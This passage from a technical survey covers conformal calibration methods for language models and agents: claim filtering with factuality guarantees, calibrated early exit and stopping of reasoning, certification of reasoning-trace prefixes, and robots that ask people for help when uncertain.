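| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with a small GPT-2 | a classifier assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | its word overlap with a human summary, measured by ROUGE-L, is at least 0.35 |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |

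Each experiment used a δ of 0.05 and was repeated 100 times. The average error rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it. For the trivia questions, averaged over the range of targets, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples. For the longer texts, taking a fixed number of samples produced sets of competitive size. The best stopping rule, based only on the highest score in the set, took far fewer unnecessary samples.

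A doctor given a set with one acceptable X-ray report must still find out which one it is. Quach and colleagues therefore also calibrate a threshold for single sentences, so that all the sentences scoring above it are correct with a chosen probability. The model's own probability was a poor score because it depends on the preceding text, so a correct sentence can score low merely because it follows a wrong one. A separate classifier that judged each sentence by itself let the program keep more sentences.

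### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns one answer instead of a set. The method splits the answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes those below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new text. The scoring method that worked best was to sample five more answers to the same prompt and count how many contained the claim.

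A text can be treated as a prediction set containing every statement that implies it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", for example, includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". If the set contains the truth, the text is correct. Deleting a claim makes the text less specific and the set larger.

To calibrate, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from each labelled answer. Suppose a biography has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 3 is false. The threshold has to be just above 3, which also removes the true claim with a score of 1. These thresholds are the nonconformity scores, and the method applies the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of them to new answers. By the rank proof, a new answer filtered this way has no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

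An empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct, which means that any target is attainable by deleting enough. The practical question is how much text survives. Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets:

- For short biographies, at most 30% of the original answers were entirely correct. Deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%.
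- For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised correctness from 78% to about 93%.
- For mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised correctness by about 15 percentage points, from 75%.

At the 80% target, most biographies lost around half of their claims, so the method was not just deleting every claim from the hard ones. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, and the filtered answer kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his years of birth and death. However, with 25 prompts for calibration and 25 for testing, measured correctness varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

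The mathematics problems also show a weakness of scoring claims separately. Deleting one step can leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Famous and obscure subjects

A method that meets a 90% guarantee across all biographies can succeed much less often for little-known people. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and used page views as a measure of fame. They counted a filtered biography as a success if it had at most three false claims, because the available confidence scores were too weak for a stricter standard. With a single filtering threshold, the error rate was substantially higher for people with fewer page views.

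Their remedy is a threshold that depends on features of the prompt and the answer. They fit it by quantile regression, using the pinball loss on the lowest safe thresholds of the calibration answers. The new answer's own value is unknown, so, as in full conformal prediction, the method tries out possible values for it. If the features indicate membership of groups, such as bands of page views, the result is

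P(the filtered answer meets the standard | group) = 1 − α for every group.

The groups may overlap, but the user has to name them in advance. The equality is exact because the method adds a little randomness to the threshold. In the experiment, the method held error rates close to the target at every level of fame by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

The same researchers also found that a 90% target can remove nearly all of an answer's claims. For GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, filtering by the score based on repeated sampling kept 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the figure to 39%. Mohri and Hashimoto had kept far more, but with a stronger model, other kinds of questions and mostly lower targets.

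Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target probability vary by question. A model fitted on separate data chooses each target so that at least 70% of the claims should be kept, and the user sees the target with the answer. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", the method removed almost the whole answer with a fixed 90% target but kept almost all of it with a 63% target. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were accurate. Among answers with a stated probability of about 70%, for example, about 70% had no unsupported claims. Showing a separate probability for each answer is more honest than promising the same one for all, but a reader who gets a 63% answer still has to check it.

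### The false share of the remaining claims

A long answer with one false claim in twenty fails a standard that requires every claim to be correct, but many readers would accept it. An alternative loss is the share of false claims among those the filter keeps. Unlike the earlier losses, this share can rise as the filter becomes stricter.

Suppose an answer has four claims, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the second is false. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all four, so 25% are false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes two true claims, and the false share rises to 50%. At 0.85, only the first claim remains, and the false share drops to zero. Conformal risk control is not valid for losses like this one, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Its inventors gave an example in which the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target.

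One fix is to replace each answer's loss with its highest loss at the same or any stricter threshold. The answer above is then assigned a loss of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, although its true loss there is 25%. This restores the guarantee but deletes more claims than necessary.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, whose main subject is control of a system's policy itself, apply the precaution to the average instead of to each answer. They start from the strictest threshold λ and relax it for as long as

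(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and stop before the first violation. Different answers have their peaks at different thresholds, so the average has smaller peaks than the single curves do.

Their guarantee is slightly weaker than the original one. The expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast any loss can change with the threshold, and ε limits how much the chosen threshold changes on average when one calibration case replaces another. With K = 5 and ε = 0.002, the extra term is one percentage point. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), Anastasios Angelopoulos reaches a related result by splitting the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that this stability controls the risk, so another source of stability can replace monotonicity.

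The false share of a single answer jumps whenever a claim is removed. With a hard cut-off, no finite K exists and the bound is infinite, so only experiments support using the method this way. Prinster and colleagues tested it on the medical answers from Cherian and colleagues' study. Averaged over 25 random splits, the false share stayed at or below every target they tried. The method also kept at least as many of the true claims as Learn then Test or the answer-by-answer precaution, and often many more. The comparison with Learn then Test is not quite equal, because Learn then Test also protects against unlucky calibration sets.

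A target of 10% means something different here than it does for Mohri and Hashimoto. If every answer had ten claims, one of them false, the average share of false claims would meet the target, but no answer would be entirely correct.

### Questions the model never answers correctly

Conformal risk control assumes that the most cautious setting always meets the target. This holds when that setting deletes every claim, but it can fail when the setting returns every sampled answer, because all of them may be wrong.

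*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* estimates the lowest attainable error rate as the number of calibration questions without an acceptable sample, divided by n + 1. In its experiments with five models and six datasets, coverage typically fell short of the target when the target error rate was below this limit, and was otherwise close to or above the target. Taking more samples lowered the limit, but by less and less.

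For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on 60% of questions, a 5% chance on another 20%, and no chance on the remaining 20%. Five samples will include a correct answer for about 63% of questions, 20 samples for 73%, and 50 samples for 78%, but no number of samples can exceed 80%.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* calls this limit the matchability ceiling and measures how low it can be. Its main experiments use three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, 50 sampled answers per question, and a coverage target of 90%. With Qwen3-8B, coverage on three datasets of factual questions was 81.1% (TriviaQA), 53.3% (PopQA) and 36.7% (SimpleQA). In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage equalled the share of questions for which any sample matched the reference answer, meaning that the prediction sets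 contained a correct answer whenever one had been sampled.

The larger model helped only a little. The share of questions with a match rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, and on SimpleQA the larger model reached only 36.6%. Stronger models should know more answers, but the ceiling applies to any model that gets some questions wrong every time.

A system can try to recognise such questions in advance. A classifier that saw only the question selected those the model could probably answer, and coverage averaged 74% among them, compared with 65% overall. This does not raise coverage for the other questions. The system can also add "I don't know" to the set, which counts as a success if no sample matches the reference. Counted this way, coverage averaged 92.4%. But the system added the label to 45.9% of its sets, and in about four out of ten of those cases a correct answer was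 among the samples.

### The grader and the prompts

All these guarantees apply to the grader's verdicts. Quach and colleagues prove that if the grader never accepts a bad answer during calibration, the guarantee also holds for the true standard, so a grader can safely be too strict. Requiring an exact match with a correct reference meets this condition, but word overlap does not, because a summary that omits the word "not" can share almost all its words with the reference and still have the opposite meaning.

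Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data by hand, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Labelling thousands of answers this way is hard. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also written the answers, whether a reference response supported each claim. Another language model had written many of the references, and only 201 questions had gold-standard answers from physicians. If such a grader misses a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a 90% guarantee ensures only that 85% are free of false claims.

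The guarantees also hold only on average over prompts like those in the calibration set, so they can fail if harder questions become more common. Cherian and colleagues calibrate for each group of questions, which would keep the average at the target under any mix of those groups, as long as the distribution of questions within each group stays the same.

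## 2022–2026: guarantees for stopping early and for keeping part of a reasoning trace

A developer can calibrate a threshold on whole answers even when the threshold controls much smaller steps. It may determine how much computation a program uses for each token, or whether the program stops reasoning after a given paragraph. These individual decisions don't need their own guarantees if the developer judges each candidate threshold by its effect on complete outputs.

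### Leaving the network early

A language model computes each token by passing a hidden state through a stack of layers, and the last layer's state gives the probabilities for the next token. For easy tokens, the prediction often stops changing after the first layer or two. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that skips the remaining layers once a confidence score reaches a threshold λ. Of the three scores tested, the gap between the two highest token probabilities let the model skip the most layers.

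When a token skips layers, it has no hidden states at those layers for later tokens to use. The researchers filled these gaps by copying the state from the layer where the model had stopped, which barely reduced output quality. In one test, an 8-layer T5 model stopped at the first layer where the most probable token was the same as at the final layer. It used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

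Wrong tokens do more damage, especially early ones. When the researchers replaced one token of a summary with the model's tenth choice and let the model continue, the summary suffered more the earlier the replacement came, because more text followed it. They therefore made the threshold stricter at the start:

λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N),

where t is the token's position, N the maximum length and τ a setting for how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 4, it falls from 0.55 to about 0.45. A single number, λ, still controls the whole schedule.

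Schuster and colleagues measure how much the complete output differs from the full model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, because requiring every token to match would be needlessly strict. For example, "The concert was long and wonderful" departs from "the concert was wonderful and long" at the fourth word but means the same. The method uses Learn then Test to keep the expected difference below a tolerance, with 95% confidence. The calibration prompts need no labels, because the full model's outputs serve as the reference.

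Each threshold changes the model's later inputs, so the developer generates new calibration outputs for every candidate threshold on a list fixed in advance. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, the simplest test accepts a threshold only if the average difference is at most 0.061.

The table shows the average number of layers per token, out of eight, and the increase in speed.

| Tolerance | News summaries | English to French | Questions about a passage |
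|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| 0.25 | 2.62 (2.57×) | 1.76 (2.83×) | 1.03 (1.88×) |

Stopping early saves time but doesn't always reduce total computation. To find the two highest probabilities, the model must score the whole vocabulary at every layer. For summaries with a tolerance of 0.1, this more than doubled the operations per token, although the hardware can do much of that work in parallel.

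### Stopping when the answer has settled

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and they often keep writing after they have reached their final answer. A stopping threshold doesn't change the text before the stopping point, so the developer can generate each calibration trace once and reuse it for every candidate threshold.

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe, a small linear model that takes the reasoning model's hidden states as input. After each step, the probe estimates the probability that answering now would give the same answer as using the full budget. In one example, the model first found the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, and the probe estimated a 72% chance of a match. The estimate fell to 48% when the model began to check its work, then rose to 98.5% when it arrived at 63 again.

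A probe that predicts whether the answer is correct has no safe setting to fall back on, because the model never solves some problems, even with the full budget. A probe that predicts whether the answer matches the full-budget answer does have one, because using the full budget guarantees a match. In the experiments, the correctness probe was overconfident, while the matching probe generally stayed within its error target.

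Wu and colleagues reduced the number of reasoning tokens in three reasoning models by up to 60%, without losing accuracy, on questions from the same collection as the calibration set. On three other benchmarks, the reduction was at most 20%. The 60% result comes from only 50 test questions, too few to verify error rates closely.

Their guarantee also bounds the probe's error, not the share of changed answers. If the program stops at an estimated probability of 0.8 and the answer would have changed, the loss is 0.8. An average loss of 0.1 could therefore mean that up to 12.5% of answers would have changed.

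### Giving up on hopeless problems

A program that stops only when the model is confident will spend its whole budget on problems the model can't solve. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a second threshold for giving up. The program stops when confidence reaches the upper threshold or falls to the lower one, and the lower threshold rises as the model uses up its budget:

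λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB))).

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far, B is the budget, l and u are the threshold's lowest and highest values, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets when it rises. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the confidence threshold is 4% after 2,000 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 86% after 8,000.

Each threshold has its own loss. For stopping at the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong. For stopping at the lower one, it is the share of steps, from the stopping step onward, at which the model would have had the correct answer. If the program stops at step 6 of 10 and the model would have been right at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/5. A 10% limit on this loss could allow the program to stop on 25% of all questions shortly before the model would have solved them.

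Wang, Suresh and colleagues choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one. They concede that this is less rigorous, because the lower threshold changes which questions can still reach the upper one. They also assume that each risk changes in only one direction as its threshold rises.

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, choosing the thresholds from 50 problems at a time. Many runs exceeded the risk target without an allowance for sampling error, but the measured risk stayed below the target once the allowance was added. The lower threshold saved few tokens when three in four problems were solvable. When only one in four was solvable, the model often ran to the end of its budget with the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower one saved many tokens.

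### Comparison with a fixed budget

The simplest way to save tokens is to cut every trace at the same length. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared this policy with a learned stopping rule, under which the model gives provisional answers along the way. The rule uses a small classifier with features such as the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer has changed.

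A question counts as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the shortened reasoning does not. For example, Qwen3-32B used 1,060 tokens of reasoning on a question about Allen's age ten years from now. Its provisional answers at seven points from 0 to 1,024 tokens were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The correct answer is 109, so stopping after 256 tokens loses the question, while stopping after 512 keeps it and saves about half the reasoning.

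Both policies had to pass the same Learn then Test check, which guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 5% of questions are lost. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved for some of the 15 combinations of task and model, and the average over all 15.

| Task and model | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 25.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 19.2 |
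| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 20.5 | 22.7 |

With the two Qwen3 models on the open-answer mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH-500, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget. Its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the fixed budget saved more with all four models. Full reasoning gets 18% to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and the fixed budget cuts every long trace on those failed questions without risk, because there is no correct answer to lose.

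GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. For one in ten of those answered correctly with full reasoning, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A single token budget must be large enough for these questions, but the learned rule can stop sooner on others.

Dong and colleagues certified four rules together, each based on a single signal such as confidence. These rules saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 cases. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, its rule needs a very cautious threshold to meet a 5% limit.

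The guarantee did not reliably carry over to new tasks. When the researchers calibrated on one benchmark and tested on another, policies lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed all 18. Wang, Suresh and colleagues had found their thresholds safe when they switched between AIME and GPQA, but they tested only that pair of datasets.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished trace

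A verifier can score completed traces, and a program can accept only those above a threshold to limit the share of wrong answers among them. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, examines how well this works with 67 to 158 labelled calibration problems. With 20 candidate thresholds, a 10% limit on wrong answers among accepted traces and 90% confidence, the method needs at least 51 accepted calibration traces with no errors.

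The method often cannot certify any threshold, so it accepts nothing. When the target error rate was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, this happened in at least 90% of calibration draws for 15 of 21 combinations of model and verifier signal. Accepting nothing counts as valid, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If a method fails in at most a fraction δ of all draws but accepts something in only a fraction P of them, up to δ/P of the thresholds it issues can exceed the error limit. In one simulated setting, 69% of the issued thresholds exceeded the limit, although the failure rate over all draws was at most 0.3%. Most exceeded it only slightly, typically by 4% to 12% of the target.

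### Keeping the steps before the first error

Rejecting a whole trace also throws away good work, since many wrong solutions begin with several correct steps. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, present CROP, which keeps the beginning of a trace and withholds the rest. It works as follows:

1. Give every step of a finished trace a score for its risk of containing an error.
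2. Keep the longest run of steps from the start whose scores are all at or below a threshold.
3. Count the run as contaminated if it contains a step that the annotators marked as wrong.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (contaminated calibration runs + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

In one GSM8K problem, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly found that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left, but then gave the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step scored 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. The later division of 32 by 104 scored just 0.043 because its arithmetic is sound even though the total is wrong, so a filter that judged each step separately could have kept it.

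Raising the threshold can only lengthen the run, and a longer run still contains any earlier error. Contamination therefore never decreases as the threshold rises, as conformal risk control requires. The rank proof also applies directly. Each trace reduces to one number, the highest score among the steps up to and including the first error, and the run is contaminated exactly when the threshold is at least that number. With 99 calibration traces and α = 0.05, the threshold may contaminate up to four runs. A new trace's run is then contaminated only if its number ranks among the five lowest of 100, which has a probability of at most 5% when whole traces are exchangeable.

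The 5% is a share of all traces, including those without errors. If one trace in four contains an error, up to 20% of the flawed traces can still have an error in the part that CROP keeps.

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with accepting or rejecting whole traces, calibrating both at α = 0.05. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% of steps and the whole-trace method kept 77.9%. On a set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 97.2% and 95.8%. The GSM8K gain is uncertain because the 95% intervals, ±4.3 and ±2.0 points, overlap. CROP's cuts were also closer on average to the first error, missing it on GSM8K by 11.7% of the trace's length, compared with 15.9% for the whole-trace method.

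On several of the six datasets, CROP kept a smaller share of the steps when it used a verifier with a higher AUROC. AUROC, the usual measure of a verifier, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It does not account for where in the trace a scoring mistake occurs, although a false alarm at step 2 of a ten-step trace removes nine steps and one at step 10 removes only one. It is therefore better to choose a verifier for this purpose by comparing how much of the trace each one keeps at the same risk.

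### Claims that depend on other claims

The steps of an argument can branch, so a mistake in one branch doesn't necessarily invalidate another. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the proof that √2 is irrational as an example: "p² is even" is justified only if the answer also keeps "p² = 2q²".

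Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. For a given threshold, their method removes every claim with a higher risk score, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. Calibration sets the threshold so that the remaining claims are coherently factual with at least the chosen probability. This lower bound holds even if the graphs are poor, provided that the labels for the remaining claims are correct, but poor graphs may make the method remove more claims than necessary.

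The experiments used the GPT-4 answers to mathematics problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. The method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and it kept nearly 90% of them at 85% coherent factuality. Filtering each claim separately fell short of the target under this stricter definition. However, with a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct final answer. GPT-4o also had difficulty drawing graphs for long answers with many claims.

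Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, turn the same idea into a stopping rule. The program builds a graph of claims one at a time, adding each claim after those it depends on, and stops when a risk score for the whole graph passes a threshold. The score must never fall as the graph grows, or the program might stop when adding more claims would have brought the score back below the threshold. A learned score can fall, so the method adds a penalty for each claim that is large enough to outweigh any drop.

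With a 95% target on GSM8K, this method kept only 18% of the steps. CROP's 81.6% is not directly comparable because the two methods use different scores and data. Wang, Shi and colleagues also calibrate only on traces that contain an error, which is stricter than allowing errors in 5% of all traces.

### Rewriting what was cut

A model can finish the solution again from the kept steps. Cheung and colleagues tested this with four models on two datasets, comparing CROP's prefix with the question alone, the full trace, and a trace accepted or rejected as a whole. CROP's prefix led to more correct answers than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations, with a largest gain of 5.5 percentage points. With Llama 3.1, CROP was 1.2 points worse than the best alternative on both datasets.

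Among flawed traces that had led to a wrong answer, cutting exactly at the first error raised accuracy by about 20 points compared with supplying the full trace. When the kept part included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues found a similar benefit from coherent text. GPT's error rate was 28% on the original questions, 26% when it completed answers whose claims had been filtered separately, and 10% when it completed answers filtered for coherence with a 95% target.

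These improvements were observed in experiments and are not guaranteed. CROP's guarantee covers part of a finished trace. It does not extend to a new continuation, because the calibration set had no examples from the process that produces one. To get a guarantee for the repaired answer, a developer could treat scoring, cutting and rewriting as one system and calibrate on its complete outputs.

CROP also depends on the steps a model writes down, and does not establish that those steps produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model writes only its answer, CROP has no steps to score, and the developer has to calibrate on the answer itself.

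## 2023–2026: robots and agents calibrated on whole trajectories

A robot cannot undo switching on a microwave with a metal bowl inside, whereas a program can remove a wrong step from a finished reasoning trace before anyone relies on it. The robot therefore has to detect its uncertainty before it acts. Each action also changes the robot's next observation, just as each token changes a language model's next input.

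### Asking when more than one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions and a person helps when the plan is uncertain. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different possible next actions.
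2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability of each letter.
4. It keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is the calibrated threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the correct one, or stops the robot if it is missing.

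The letters remove a bias against long descriptions, since the probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every extra token.

The nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the correct option, and the threshold is calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios. If a task has a single action, the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the task fails only when the prediction set lacks the correct option. Under these conditions, a coverage guarantee is also a guarantee of task success. Ren and colleagues want the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. With 400 scenarios, a success target of 85% then requires aiming for about 89% coverage.

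### One score for the whole trajectory

Most household tasks take several actions, and the situations within one task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole trajectory as one case. The trajectory's score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step.

Suppose a task has three steps, and the correct options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.35 and 0.9. The second step has the lowest probability, so the trajectory's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If calibration on many such trajectories gives a threshold of 0.75, then at each step of a new task the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

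In theory, the prediction set consists of complete sequences of actions, which the robot can't list in advance because the later situations haven't happened yet. But the lowest probability among a sequence's actions is at least 0.25 exactly when every action's probability is at least 0.25. A sequence therefore belongs to the full set exactly when each of its actions belongs to the set for its step, so the robot can build these smaller sets as it goes.

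As with the worst-step score in ConformalNL2LTL, all the sets in a trajectory contain the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. This bound doesn't shrink as the trajectory gets longer, unlike the (1 − α)^L bound of dynamic conformal beam search, but the robot asks for help more often on longer tasks.

### Why the person's answers matter

To collect a calibration trajectory, someone labels the correct option at each step and the robot carries it out, so these trajectories contain only situations that follow correct actions. A robot acting on its own would eventually make a mistake and reach situations unlike any in the calibration data.

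The proof that the guarantee survives this compares the actual run with an ideal run, in which the robot takes the correct option at every step of the same new task. The ideal run is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, so with probability at least 1 − α all its prediction sets contain the correct option. Both runs start in the same situation. If the first set contains only the correct option, the robot takes it, and if it also contains others, the person picks the correct one. Either way, the second situation is the same in both runs, and the argument repeats. The runs separate only when a set misses the correct option, which already counts as a failure.

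The person thus supplies a correct next choice after whatever has happened so far, which free text generation lacks. In the terms used earlier for text, the robot's prefix stays identical to a reference prefix until the first miss.

The guarantee assumes that the person answers every question correctly. If people gave at least one wrong answer in 2% of tasks, a 90% guarantee would fall to 88%. It also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out what the model proposes, and that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks.

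Some tasks have several acceptable answers, such as bringing either of two sodas. For these, the calibration trajectories follow the most probable acceptable option. The person answering must choose the same way, because another acceptable choice could lead to situations that calibration did not include. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of probability and ask the person for the first acceptable one.

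### Success and requests for help

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates in several steps, according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the instructions. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled one-step requests, such as putting a drink in "the drawer" when there were two. The target was 75% for the sorting task and 85% for the kitchen tasks.

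Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated method that adds options until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that both methods would produce the same number of correct plans in simulation.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 72% |
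| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

If the person answers correctly, a plan is correct when every set contains the right option, so the first column also measures coverage. Both KnowNo figures are close to their targets, although the sorting result comes from only 50 trials and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In the kitchen, 11% of tasks failed despite a correct plan, mostly because of errors in perception and movement, which the guarantee does not cover.

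The robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, needed more help. It was strongly biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, and in the kitchen it had to ask for help 86% of the time to reach the same 87% of correct plans.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) defines trajectory coverage as the probability that every step's set contains its true label, and notes that nobody can observe it during use, when the labels are unknown. An operator can observe only how often the system asks questions, which is not an estimate of how often it is wrong. In the sorting task, the system asked questions in 92% of trials, while 24% of the plans were wrong.

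### Steering a robot's movements

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out the action it has chosen. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies worst-step calibration to a robot whose policy, the program that generates its movements, may be unable to do the task. The policy proposes ten movements, a second model predicts the outcome of each, and a third describes those outcomes in words. A vision-language model then assigns probabilities to the described outcomes and to "none of the above".

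If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over and guides the arm.

When several outcomes would be correct, Yuan and colleagues calculate the score from the least probable one, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable. If two correct outcomes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, Yuan and colleagues' score is 0.8 and KnowNo's would be 0.5. Yuan and colleagues' prediction sets are therefore larger, but they have the chosen probability of containing every correct outcome, so the robot is less likely to guess which one the person wanted.

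They calibrated on 80 scenarios and tested on 40, with a coverage target of 85%, which they report reaching in simulation and on two tasks with a real arm. To reach the target without constant questions, they first had the vision-language model list what the person might have meant. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list would cover both left-handed and right-handed people.

Calibration and questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points (three of 20 trials) over an uncalibrated version. When the robot placed a cup in a bin, people also had to intervene less, for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered requests for help.

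After a question, the system rewrites the instruction and queries the vision-language model again. The coverage theorem doesn't clearly apply to this second round, because the calibration procedure labels the original instructions without rewriting them. Yuan and colleagues also use the corrections to improve the policy, then recalibrate because its movements have changed.

### Why confidence in each step is not enough

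Calibrating each step separately and multiplying the confidences can give the wrong confidence for a whole trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coin flip. Suppose an agent has to complete two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes both steps half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each confidence is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes both.

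For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

It gives the two coin results when ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 81% if they are independent and 85.5% if ρ = 0.5. Depending on the correlation, it can be anything from 80% to 90%. With more steps, even the correlations between all pairs are not enough to determine the chance that every step succeeds. Worst-step calibration avoids the problem because each calibration trajectory already reflects the dependence between its steps.

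Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in real runs. In chains of separate questions, they found weak evidence of a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, the one where the questions shared a context. In ALFWorld, a simulated household controlled by text commands, the correlation was clearly positive for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the per-step success rates underestimated how often the agent got that far without an error.

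Positive correlation between an agent's steps makes the product of their confidences too low, so it cannot by itself explain a product that is much too high. The individual confidences may be inaccurate, or success at one step may make failure at another more likely, as in the second version of the coin example.

The coin example depends on what counts as a successful step. If a step counted as successful only when the task could still succeed afterwards, the first step in the second version would always fail, and a confidence of 1/2 would no longer be calibrated. But applying this definition during a run requires knowing how the run could end, which is the original problem.

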